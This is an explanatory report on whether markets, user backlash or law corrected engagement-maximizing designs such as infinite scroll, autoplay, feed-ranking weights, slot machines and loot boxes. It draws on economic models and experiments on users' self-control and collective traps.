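# Whether markets and public backlash corrected engagement-maximizing design in social media and gambling

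## How the designs work and what would count as correcting them

Engagement-maximizing design means building and tuning a product to raise measured use, such as time spent, sessions, clicks or spins. Social media companies do it because they sell advertising, and users who stay longer see more of it. Gambling companies do it because they keep a share of every stake. In both industries, many heavy users say they would rather use the product less. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, puts average TikTok use at 137 minutes a day, up from 27 in 2019. It also cites a 2025 survey in which nearly half of American teenagers said they spent too much time on social platforms.

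When customers dislike something about a product but keep using it, competitors, angry users, journalists or whistleblowers might still get it changed. It might instead take legislators and judges, or nobody might succeed. Telling these outcomes apart requires knowing what the designs are and how much a company would have to change to undo one.

### Feeds that do not end

Older websites broke a long list into numbered pages. Infinite scroll removes the breaks by fetching more items and adding them below as the reader nears the bottom, so the reader never reaches an end. It began as a convenience. According to *The User Condition 02*, the Institute of Network Cultures' chronology of web interfaces, a Microsoft team built a version for image search in 2005 after seeing how often people clicked through to further pages. The designer Aza Raskin came up with his own version in 2006. Matt (2006),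 in the blog post *No more “more” pages?*, quoted Atul Varma of Humanized, the company behind Raskin's version, who reasoned that readers who must click for the next page "are pulled from the world of content to the world of navigation".

Raskin now says he was blind to how companies would use infinite scroll. In *I regret it*, an interview with Masters of Scale, he estimates that scrolling wastes half a million human lifetimes every month. That is around 12 billion hours a day, or more than two hours for each of five billion people, so he seems to be counting nearly all social media use as waste. It is easier to defend the narrower complaint that infinite scroll removed the bottom of the page, where a reader had to decide whether to go on.

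Autoplay does the same for video by starting the next clip when one ends. Slot machines have a version that starts the next spin automatically. Push notifications appear on the phone's screen while the app is closed, so they reach people who have already stopped using it. Public like counts under a post give the person who posted it a reason to come back and check.

An endless feed also needs an order, and on most large platforms a formula supplies it. For each post that a user could see next, a trained model predicts how likely that user is to take various actions. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

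score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + … + (weightₙ × predictionₙ)

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, a paper by engineers at Meta, give this as the core of Instagram's feed ranking, with predictions for likes, comments, shares, saves, follows and time spent, among others. (The live version also multiplies some groups of terms together.) Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, described the formula that Twitter published in 2023 as standard for the industry, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

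X (formerly Twitter) published a newer set of weights in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. The weight for tapping "not interested" was −43.2 that month, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release of the code. As an example, suppose post A is a pleasant photograph from a museum the viewer follows, and post B is a stranger's jab at a politician the viewer admires. The percentages below are invented.

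| Predicted action | Weight | Post A, chance | Post A, points | Post B, chance | Post B, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 8% | 0.400 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.5% | 0.100 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.5% | −0.216 |
| Score | | | 0.127 | | 0.304 |

Post B ranks first, although the viewer is five times as likely to like post A and five times as likely to tap "not interested" on post B. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code, describes further adjustments X makes to the scores. One multiplies the score of a post from an unfollowed account by 0.75, which lowers post B to 0.228, still ahead of post A. Another adds 15, a number set in a configuration file, to the reply weight when the viewer and the poster follow each other. If that had been true of post A, it would have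 scored 0.277 and ranked first.

The weights apply to predictions about what one viewer will do. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. People often misread this, and a claim circulated that one report cancels 468 likes because the weight for a report is 468 times the weight for a like. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and only matters with a large weight.

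Instagram picks the weights mostly through an automated search that tries settings on live users and moves toward those that do better on a few chosen metrics. Chen and colleagues describe six additions to the formula and judge five of them primarily on sessions, meaning separate visits to the app. The gains look tiny. Adding the predicted chance that a user shares a post outside Instagram raised such shares by 59% but sessions by only 0.09%. The engineers write that even small gains in sessions matter at Instagram's scale. They do not always try to maximize time spent, though. One of the six additions helped people find more posts of a kind they had asked for, and Meta shipped it even though it reduced time spent by 0.1%.

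### Slot machines and loot boxes

A variable-ratio reward comes after an unpredictable number of actions. A café card that earns a free cup after every ten purchases is a fixed-ratio reward, and the customer knows exactly when the cup will come. If the free cup came at random, once in ten purchases on average, each purchase would have the same chance of earning it, even after nine failures in a row. *Key Issues in Product-Based Harm Minimisation* (Parke, Parke and Blaszczynski, 2016), a review of research on gambling products, concludes that unpredictable payouts keep people playing through repeated losses, but warns that much of the laboratory work on slot features is not yet supported by evidence from real venues.

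On a slot machine, software called a random number generator produces each outcome and the reels display it. *How can gaming machines meet their %RTP if they are random?*, a guide from Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, gives the example of a machine with three reels of 20 positions each, which makes 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 equally likely combinations. At 50p a game, 8,000 games cost £4,000. If every combination came up once, the prizes would total £3,600. The machine's return to player, the share of stakes it pays back on average, is therefore 90%. The remaining 10%, which the operator keeps on average, is the house edge.

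A player's return in one session can be far from the average. Only 56 of the 8,000 combinations pay anything, or about one spin in 143. More than half of the prize money is in a £250 jackpot that comes up on average once in 1,000 spins, and a player who misses it gets back about 40p of each pound staked. At 600 spins an hour, about 55% of hour-long sessions would pass without a jackpot. The regulator notes that a fully random game typically needs a million or more plays to settle at its stated percentage, far more than anyone plays in an evening.

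Designers can change the rhythm of the wins without changing the price. Real machines let the player bet on many lines at once, and Parke and colleagues cite a study in which playing the maximum number of lines raised the share of spins that paid something from 16% to 48%, with the payback percentage unchanged. Many of those payouts are smaller than the stake. Designers can also change the price itself. In the regulator's example, one extra cherry on the third reel lifts the payback from 90% to 92%. British law sets no minimum, according to the Gambling Commission's *Return to player*, which also explains that on a random machine earlier results have no effect on the next spin. (Some machines, known as compensated, do adjust the odds to bring the payback toward its target.)

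What play costs depends on speed as well:

expected hourly loss = stake × spins per hour × house edge

A slot with a £1 stake, a spin every six seconds and a 10% edge has an expected loss of £1 × 600 × 10% = £60 an hour. The loss is proportional to each of the three factors, so a spin every three seconds doubles it to £120. The 10% applies to every pound staked, including winnings that the player stakes again, so she can easily lose much more than a tenth of the money she brought. The sign on the machine does little to make this clear. Most operators state the return to player, but the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy, warned in *Comprehension of gambling odds* (2022) that the existing formats may hinder understanding. The industry's gross gambling yield is the total that all customers lose, meaning stakes minus winnings paid out.

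The formula assumes that people play for a fixed number of hours, but they may not. Parke and colleagues report evidence that at least some problem gamblers respond to a lower maximum stake by playing for longer, and automatic play makes longer sessions easier. They consider automatic play a plausible risk in theory, because it gives players less chance to take in each loss, but they found little empirical evidence either way.

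A loot box is a video game item with random contents. Players buy it with money, or with a game currency that money can buy, and find out only afterwards whether it contains something rare or common.

Critics often compare social feeds to slot machines. The comparison is fairly close for scrolling, because each swipe may bring a good post or a dull one, and more swipes bring more good posts. It is less close for likes, which arrive over time however often someone checks the phone.

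### The test

Commercial pressure works well on defects that are obvious to both users and the company. If an app crashes whenever someone opens a photograph, users notice at once, know what to blame, and complain or switch to something else. The company probably finds out before the complaints arrive, because it can see sessions fall.

Infinite scroll gives no such signal. Each new post is mildly welcome when it appears. The harm comes later, as a lost evening or a bad night's sleep, and no single post caused it. The company counts the feature as a success because sessions and minutes went up, and a tuning process like Instagram's will keep it and favor similar features. What people engage with can also differ from what they endorse. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that a Stanford-led team surveyed 715 X users about their values and found that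 X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values than posts that matched them. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds to their own taste, and those feeds resembled an engagement-maximizing feed less than randomly ordered feeds did.

None of this proves that what people say they want is what they truly want. People may also say they want to read more serious news and still not read it. Someone who complains about scrolling but keeps doing it may value it more than she admits, and in that case the market is serving her and there is nothing to correct. People disagree about how much weight to give what users choose in the moment and what they later say they wanted, and experiments can only partly settle this. It is easier to establish whether a design changed and why.

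In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways in which customers discipline a firm. The first is exit, in which customers leave and the firm sees its revenue fall. The second is voice, or complaint, which includes angry reviews, petitions and boycott threats, as well as employees taking documents to the press. A firm can learn from complaints which feature people object to, while lost revenue shows only that something is wrong.

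Engagement-maximizing design is hard to correct through either exit or voice. To leave, users need an alternative, which is hard to find when their friends are all on one app, and they need to be able to stop, which the design makes harder. Hirschman also worried that the customers who care most about quality leave first and take their complaints with them. In social media, the people most bothered by a feed would delete the app, and the company would keep tuning it for those who stayed. Enough public complaint avoids this problem, but a company can wait out a month of bad press as long as usage holds.

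Law is a third channel, which includes statutes, regulators' orders, court judgments and settlements. It can bind a company whose customers are not leaving, and it can bind all competitors at once, so that the first to drop a profitable feature does not lose business to the rest. The channels overlap in practice, since a public outcry can produce a statute and a company may change a feature "voluntarily" a month before trial. Judging which channel deserves more credit for a change requires looking at the order of events and at what the company could have expected if it had done nothing.

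Outcomes fall on a scale of five steps.

| Step | What happens | On a feed | On a slot machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | The feature stays as it was | Infinite scroll continues | Same stakes and speed |
| Disclosure | The company informs users about the feature or its cost | Published ranking weights | A payback percentage on the machine |
| Optional tool | Users get a control that they must switch on | A time limit in the settings | A loss limit the player may set |
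| Changed default | The feature is off or weaker unless the user asks for it back | Autoplay off at first | A low loss limit the player can raise |
| Feature removed | Users cannot restore it | A feed that stops | No automatic play, or a lower maximum stake |

A correction is a lasting change that removes or weakens the feature for the people it affects, so only the last two steps count. Disclosures and optional tools do not, because the design keeps running for everyone who does nothing. The European Commission seems to take a similar view. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from their design. Negreiro and Anaç write that optional controls might not satisfy the Commission, which named disabling infinite scroll over time as one of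 the changes it had in mind.

The scale measures how much a design changed, and a change high on it may still do little good. A well-made optional tool might help many more people than a new default that everyone switches back within a week. A correction can also be partial. If a company turns off autoplay only for children, or only in one country, it has corrected the feature only for those users. A cap on stakes removes the expensive version of a game but leaves the cheaper version in place.

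Whether a correction is lasting has to be checked over time, because software is so easy to change. Raskin told a jury in 2026 that he needed fewer than ten lines of code to add a delay that interrupts infinite scroll, according to Law360's *Instagram Could Easily Disrupt User Permascrolling, Jury Told*. Chen and colleagues note that adding a term to Instagram's ranking formula takes hours, and so does removing it. Published numbers can also mislead. Between August and December 2026, by Mick's reading, X raised its penalty for "not interested" from 43.2 to 55.72 and the weight of a like from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from about 86 likes to 79, even though the higher raw number looks like a concession to annoyed users.

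Several kinds of evidence bear on how far each channel has changed these designs, and each has limits. Economic models can show when competition would remove a harmful feature, but not whether any real market met those conditions. Experiments can isolate what a feature does to people and what they choose when offered an alternative, though they usually last only weeks and rely on volunteers. The success or failure of calmer rival apps is a direct test of exit, but apps fail for many reasons. Internal company documents show what managers knew and which changes they rejected, but leakers and lawyers chose which documents became public. The best case for voice is the 2017 players' revolt against loot boxes, where the sequence of events is unusually clear, but it is a single episode. Audits check whether companies did what a rule or a promise required. Before-and-after data from gambling can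 show how a compulsory limit affected losses, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Court records show what judges and juries ordered and what companies agreed to in settlements, though a company that settles may admit nothing.

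## Economic theory on when competition removes a harmful feature and when it does not

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. If someone scrolls for two hours when she could have closed the app at any moment, they infer that she valued those hours of scrolling more than anything else she could have done. By this reasoning, competition protects users, because a company that wasted their time would lose them to one that didn't, and the features that survived would be ones users like on balance.

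That is a good argument when people choose what is good for them, understand what they are choosing and have alternatives. Economists have built models in which one of these conditions fails. Competition still removes the harmful feature in some of these models, but in others it has no effect or makes things worse.

### Rational addiction and repeat customers

Addiction is the obvious objection to revealed preference, and Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, tried to answer it. In their model past use builds up a stock, which they call consumption capital, and the stock fades over time:

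change in stock = current use − fading rate × stock

In Becker and Murphy's model, a good is addictive for someone if using more of it now leads her to use more later, because past use makes the next dose more attractive. If the good is harmful, past use also leaves her worse off. She knows all this and weighs the future harm of each dose before taking it. She may become addicted anyway, perhaps because she cares little about the future or because a divorce or a lost job made the good more tempting. Becker and Murphy argue that preventing her from using it would make her even unhappier. They compare addicts who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't, and argue that both will act once they find a way that makes the change worthwhile.

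If this is right, regulators have no reason to protect users from themselves. *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, a paper on smoking, explains that under this theory government should act only on the harm addicts do to other people. It also reports that cigarette consumption fell after American states passed a tax increase but before they began to collect it, so smokers do look ahead. But a smoker can look ahead and still fail to stick to her plans, so the result doesn't rule out a self-control problem.

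Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than others. Becker and Murphy's theory can accommodate this because they count even a person who ignores the future entirely as rational. Rationality in this sense is therefore a weak reason to leave a fifteen-year-old's use of an endless feed unrestricted.

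A more modest argument for markets is that firms want customers to come back. Content that lengthens tonight's session may make someone less likely to open the app tomorrow, and a company that tracks retention over months should notice. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) analyzes a case in which Instagram's rival switches to very addictive content, which lengthens sessions but drives users away. Instagram might respond by showing fewer ads, and could end up with more usage than before. Competition from a worse product would then have made Instagram more pleasant to use, but the model shows only that this is possible.

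### Present bias, and not knowing about it

Present bias means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose another half hour of scrolling tonight would give someone 6 points of pleasure and 10 points of tiredness tomorrow. She counts anything in the future at half its value. Tonight she compares 6 with 5 and keeps scrolling. If she had decided the day before, both the pleasure and the tiredness would have been in the future, so she would have compared 3 with 5 and planned to stop.

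Much depends on whether she knows this about herself. If she does, economists call her sophisticated, and she would pay up to 2 points the day before for a lock on the app. If she is naive, she expects to follow her plan and pays nothing because she sees no need for a lock. A company can make money by selling a lock to sophisticated customers, but naive customers are more profitable without one. In the model in *Contract Design and Self Control* (Malmendier and Della Vigna, 2003), self-control problems reduce consumers' welfare only when the consumers are naive. The paper reports that real contracts in several industries, including gambling, fit the model's predictions. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, by Heidhues and Kőszegi, describes how this works among competing lenders. The basic repayment terms are cheap but the penalties for delay are large, and borrowers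 who misjudge themselves borrow too much and pay the penalties.

Many people are probably somewhere in between, aware that they have a problem but underestimating it. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that such people often choose commitment contracts that fail to hold them to their plans, and can end up worse off than with no contract. A gambler who agrees to pay a penalty if she exceeds her limit may exceed it anyway and have to pay the penalty too. So offering more self-control products would not necessarily solve the problem.

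### How a longer session can leave the user worse off

A platform can harm its users without meaning to. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform whose only aim is to make users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest who emptied it was hoping somebody would take it away.

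The user sees one item after another. Her considered self gets an average value *v* from each item while she is still interested, and gives up *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item there is a probability *q* that she is still interested, so on average she wants 1/(1 − *q*) items. She also has an impulsive self. With probability *p*, an item is tempting enough that she moves on to the next one without thinking, and only when this doesn't happen can she decide to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". Once she has had enough, it keeps her for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of these costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Adding up the two parts of the visit gives:

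utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The user knows roughly what a visit will be like and never opens the app if the utility is negative. The table uses *W* = 1 and starts from a feed with *v* = 1.5, *q* = 0.9 and no moreishness.

| Feed | Items she wants | Items she doesn't want | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
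| More moreish (*p* = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Moreish to the limit (*p* = 5/6) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Past the limit (*p* = 6/7) | 10 | 6 | 0, because she quits | 0 |
| Better content (*v* ≈ 1.53, *q* ≈ 0.93) | 15 | 0 | 15 | 8 |

If the platform can change only how moreish the feed is, it maximizes session length by choosing the feed in the third row, where she gets nothing out of the app and is close to leaving. If it can instead find better content, it maximizes session length by choosing the feed in the last row, where she is better off than at the start. Both feeds produce sessions of 15 items, so the platform cannot tell from session length which one it has built.

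Moreishness is not always bad, because tempting items are often more enjoyable too. Suppose *v* rises with *p*, so that *v* = 1.5 + *p*. The user is then best off at *p* ≈ 0.68, with sessions of about 12 items and a utility of 9.7. A platform that maximizes session length would choose *p* ≈ 0.93, with sessions of about 24 items and a user utility of zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement is nearly harmless if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. When it does harm users, either the content is more moreish than it should be, or it holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

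In the model, autoplay raises *p* because it gives the considered self fewer chances to step in, while a suggested break lowers *p*. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, this suggests they had already had enough. A platform can also track both how many people open the app and how long they stay, since long sessions among fewer users suggest high moreishness. A company that sells advertising might still prefer the longer sessions, even knowing all this.

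The model has no rival platform, but one can be added. Suppose another app has the same content but keeps the user for only two unwanted items, which leaves her with 3 points. If she foresees this, the first platform must do as well or lose her, so competition reduces the number of unwanted items. But if she is naive and expects to stop as soon as she has had enough, she will expect 5 points from either app and have no reason to switch.

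Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones, an assumption Becker and Murphy reject. Abrupt quitting can't settle the disagreement, because both models predict it. Becker and Murphy's addict stops all at once because moderate use of a strongly addictive good is unstable. The user in the table stops because the feed has become slightly too moreish to be worth opening. Evidence on whether people correctly predict their own use, and whether they would pay to restrict it, would be more informative.

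### Why honesty may not win customers

A rival could try to educate naive users. The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that equipment makers have good reason to do this, because a manufacturer could win buyers by charging less for parts and repairs and telling them the full lifetime cost of competitors' machines. Gabaix and Laibson showed how this strategy can fail in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*.

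In their example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests don't think about parking, phone calls and room service when they book, and each spends $20 on these extras, which the example assumes cost Hilton nothing to provide. Competition pushes the room price down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and advertises the full amount Hilton's guests pay. A guest who learns this can still book Hilton for $80 and avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi. The inconvenience is equivalent to a $10 charge, so her total is $90, less than Transparent's $100. The advertising has helped Hilton's guests and cost Hilton money, but Transparent has gained no customers, so it has no reason to advertise.

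This depends on how many guests are unaware. If only some of them buy the extras, Hilton collects less and can't discount the room as much. Hiding the price survives when

share of unaware customers > cost of avoiding the extra ÷ price of the extra

which here is $10 ÷ $20, or one half.

A free app is a bit like the cheap room, with lost time as the hidden charge. Someone who reads about manipulative design can turn off notifications and keep using an app funded by other people's attention. She doesn't need to switch to a gentler app, so its makers gain little by warning her. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because people lose evenings to an app again and again and ought to learn. Gabaix and Laibson expect people to learn about any particular charge, but they also expect new unaware customers to arrive and firms to invent new charges. Their results still hold if people know about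 the extra but underestimate how much of it they will use, which is a more believable description of a feed. Independent sources such as consumer magazines can speed up the learning, and press exposure of social media companies might do the same.

Hilton returns its hidden profits to guests through a lower room price, but an app that is already free can't easily do that. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017) found in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* that firms can keep hidden profits despite strong competition when the visible price cannot fall below some floor. A firm that revealed the hidden charges could take the whole market if informed customers still wanted the product, but no firm gains by telling them if they would rather not buy it. Deception is therefore safest for firms selling the worst products. A better alternative doesn't end the deception either, because informed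 customers switch while naive ones stay, which is close to what Hirschman feared about exit.

Heidhues and colleagues apply this to mutual funds and credit cards. They find that when a product is worth having and many firms sell it, some firm will reveal the charges and competition will work, so the argument carries over to apps only if the product is bad for the people who keep using it.

### Competing for the same hours

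Competition can make designs worse even when users know how addictive each platform is. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model platforms that each choose how addictive to be. Users benefit less from joining a more addictive platform, but once they have joined, they get more out of each additional minute and so spend more time there.

If someone has four hours a day for two apps and neither is addictive, she spends two hours on each. If the first app becomes addictive, meaning that her first hour on it gives her no satisfaction, her best choice is to spend 2.5 hours on it and 1.5 on the other, which leaves her 1.5 satisfying hours on each. The first app has gained half an hour of her time by getting worse. The second app then becomes addictive too, and she goes back to spending two hours on each, but only one hour on each is satisfying. The apps keep becoming more addictive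 until she would do better to drop one of them. A single app that already had all four hours would have gained nothing by becoming addictive.

The result reverses if a user has time to spare. A monopolist can then increase her total hours by making its app more addictive, up to the point where she would quit, and competition limits this by giving her an alternative. The effect of competition therefore depends on whether apps mostly take time from each other or from the rest of people's lives. If making a platform addictive costs money, platforms may earn more if they all hold back, though none would gain by holding back alone. Ichihashi and Kim also show that a legal limit on usage can make platforms less addictive, and that a company paid only through a fixed subscription has no reason to make its platform addictive.

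### Friends and big spenders

People also choose an app because of who else is on it. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) models how users sort themselves among platforms, with each person joining a platform only if it is above some minimum size. Suppose that 100 friends would all prefer a calmer app, but each will move only after 30 others have. Nobody will move, even if they are all sophisticated about their own habits. Experimenters have since tried to measure this trap. New apps can enter the market by offering something different. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) models AI agents that pick content from several platforms, and in that model an entrant adds value only to the extent that its best item beats the best one already available. A calmer app would therefore struggle if it had the same videos and fewer of the user's friends.

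In gambling and games, the customers who leave may not be the ones who provide most of the revenue. GambleAware, a charity that commissioned a study of online gambling accounts in Britain, reports that the 5% of accounts with the highest losses produced at least 70% of gross gambling yield in each of betting, casino games and slots in the year to June 2019. Pooled surveys of 7,767 loot box buyers suggest that the top 5% of spenders provide about half of loot box revenue.

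Suppose a company has 1,000 customers, and 50 of them supply 70% of its revenue. It adds a feature that makes those 50 spend 10% more but drives away 190 of the other 950. As a share of the original total, revenue from the big spenders rises from 70% to 77%, and revenue from the rest falls from 30% to 24%. The company has lost 19% of its customers, but its revenue has grown by 1%. Some of the big spenders may be wealthy people enjoying themselves, so concentrated revenue alone doesn't prove harm. But it does mean that the company loses little when ordinary customers leave, and that voluntarily limiting customers' heaviest losses would be expensive.

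Advertising-funded feeds should have less of this problem. Nobody can spend more than 24 hours a day on an app, which limits how far the heaviest user's time can exceed the average, whereas a gambler's losses have no such limit.

### What to look for in the evidence

Companies that compete for the same hours of users' time should be reluctant to drop a profitable feature alone, and more willing if a rule makes their competitors drop it too. Predictions about users depend on how well people recognize their own self-control problems. Low demand for limits on use is hard to interpret by itself, because neither people without a self-control problem nor people unaware of theirs will pay for such limits.

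| What to look for | If users choose consistently | If users know they have a self-control problem | If users underestimate the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of their own use | About right | About right | Too low |
| Paying for limits | Almost nobody pays | Many pay | Few pay, and some choose limits that don't hold |
| Rivals with gentler designs | Win users only if people enjoy them more overall | Win users, unless friends stay behind | Win few users |
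| Press exposure of a design | Changes little, since users already knew | Changes little, since users already knew | Some people change their settings but keep the app |
| A compulsory limit | Users resent it and look for ways around it | Users support it in advance | Users object at first and are glad of it later |

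## Experiments on what the designs do and what users would choose

Screen time alone can't show whether people enjoy scrolling that much or are failing to stop. To find out, experimenters pay some people to leave an app, or switch off one feature for them, and compare them with similar people whose apps stayed the same.

### Four weeks without Facebook

In 2018 the economists Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money each would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The economists then paid a randomly chosen group of those who had asked for less than $102 to deactivate, and published the results in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020).

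The people who left became slightly happier with their lives. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the gain at 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) on an overall index of well-being in *Digital addiction*. That would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to about 54th from the bottom. A later study, published in 2025, tested five extra weeks away from Facebook or Instagram and found a smaller gain of about 0.05.

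After four weeks off Facebook, the payment people wanted for staying away fell by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. Perhaps they had overestimated how much they would miss it, or, as Becker and Murphy's theory would suggest, the month away may have weakened the habit. Either way, Facebook kept most of its value to them. The comparison excluded anyone who wanted more than $102, so it provides little evidence about the most attached users.

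### Habits and locks

Quitting altogether is a crude test, since most people who complain about their phones want to use them less, not give them up. In 2020 Allcott and colleagues used an app installed on the Android phones of about 2,000 American adults to record their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. About 42% were content with how much they used their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

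The economists paid one randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Over the three paid weeks, use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Economists call this lasting effect habit formation, and a rational addict in Becker and Murphy's model would show it too.

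Another group received a tool that blocked an app once they reached a time limit they had set the day before. 89% used it without being paid to, and their social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. This is much harder to reconcile with revealed preference, since people without a self-control problem wouldn't pay for a tool that limits their own use.

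Participants also kept underestimating how much they would use social media in future, so they were only partly aware of their self-control problems. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), the original paper on the experiment, adds that people seemed to take little account of habit formation, the effect of today's scrolling on next week's.

The economists fitted a model to the results and estimated that participants would use social media 31% less, or 48 minutes a day less, if they had no self-control problem. That is more than twice the 22-minute reduction measured with the tool, but it depends on the model's assumptions.

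Participants also vary widely around the average. The model's estimate of daily use due to self-control problems is less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A strict limit for everyone would inconvenience the first group to help the second, so the economists favor optional tools, or default limits that people can switch off.

Several things could make the estimate wrong for today's apps. Participants came through Facebook ads, in the first year of the pandemic, before short videos had taken over most feeds. They were not typical Americans, although reweighting the sample to resemble the country raised the estimate. The researchers also walked people through setting their limits, and they expect that merely offering the tool would have done less. (The limit tools that platforms already provide are rarely used.)

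### The price of quitting alone and the price of quitting together

Both experiments tested what a person would do while her friends carried on as before. Her choice may change if her friends would leave too, and Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) put a monetary value on that difference in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They surveyed American college students in the summer of 2023, with 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users in the final samples.

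The researchers first measured how much each student would have to be paid to quit alone. Each student saw a series of offers, such as $100 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks, which rose or fell depending on her answers until they placed her price within a $20 range. A computer would then draw an offer at random. If it was above her price, she would be paid the full amount drawn to deactivate her account, and if it was below, she would keep the account. Exaggerating her price couldn't raise the payment and might lose her a deal she wanted, so she had a reason to answer honestly.

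The researchers then described a possible university-wide study in which every participating student would be asked to deactivate in return for money. Each student stated how much she would need to be paid to leave under those conditions, which showed how much of the app's value to her came from other students being on it.

In the last step, one student chose whether all participating students, herself included, would stay on the app or leave it. At first, she received no money either way. If she preferred that everyone leave, the researchers then offered her money to choose that everyone stay. A student who still chose a campus without TikTok when offered $40 to keep everyone on it was in effect paying $40 to get rid of it for four weeks.

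| What the average user was pricing | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Leaving when the others have also been asked to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first and last rows look contradictory, but they compare the app with different alternatives. A student who leaves alone is shut out of something her friends still have. If everyone leaves, there is nothing to be shut out of. The researchers write this as

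value of staying rather than leaving alone = value of the app existing − value of being left out

The average TikTok user stays on an app that makes her $24 worse off because leaving and being left out would make her $79 worse off. The difference is $55. When asked why they used an app they would rather not have on campus, students most often cited fear of missing out.

In the middle row, about 70% of the students still wanted to be paid to follow the others, even after the others had been asked to leave. In the earlier example of 100 friends who would all prefer a calmer app, each was happy to move once 30 others had. The students would, however, give up money for a decision that covered everyone. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all hold back but each does better by not holding back. A pledge or a rival app that helped friends move together might not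 be enough, because each student would be tempted to return.

The number of students in this trap is less certain. With no money at stake, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users chose to have everyone on campus leave for a month. The median Instagram user wanted to be paid $10 to agree to it. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Either a month's break on one campus appeals to more users than abolition does, or people answer differently when the question is hypothetical.

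The results probably overstate users' dislike of the apps because of who agreed to take part. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who agreed preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused, which is still a large share.

No university-wide deactivation happened, because the researchers had made it conditional on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at 45% on average, so they seem to have taken the choice seriously. The researchers ran the same procedure on map apps such as Google Maps. Students still wanted to be paid for everyone to lose those apps, which suggests the method does not classify every product as a trap.

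### Autoplay and the order of the feed

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a particular design feature. People may overuse social media because of autoplay and ranking, or because it contains their friends and many videos. Schaffner and colleagues (2024) tested autoplay alone in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*. They recruited 76 regular Netflix users in the United States, had a random half turn off autoplay for 10 to 17 days, and collected everyone's viewing records from Netflix.

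Turning off autoplay cut viewing by 21 minutes a day compared with the control group and shortened the average session by 17.6 minutes. Before the study, participants had watched about 50 minutes a day in sessions of about 56 minutes. The pause between episodes grew by only 24 seconds, so nearly all the reduction came from people stopping sooner. One participant said that having to reach for the remote made her notice how many episodes she had watched.

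These are large effects for such a small change, but they come from two groups of 38 people. Viewing rose in both groups during the study, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix, but it rose less in the group without autoplay. The records also don't show whether anyone was watching while an episode played. Several participants said they used Netflix as background noise or to fall asleep, so some of the 21 minutes may be episodes that would have played while the viewer was asleep.

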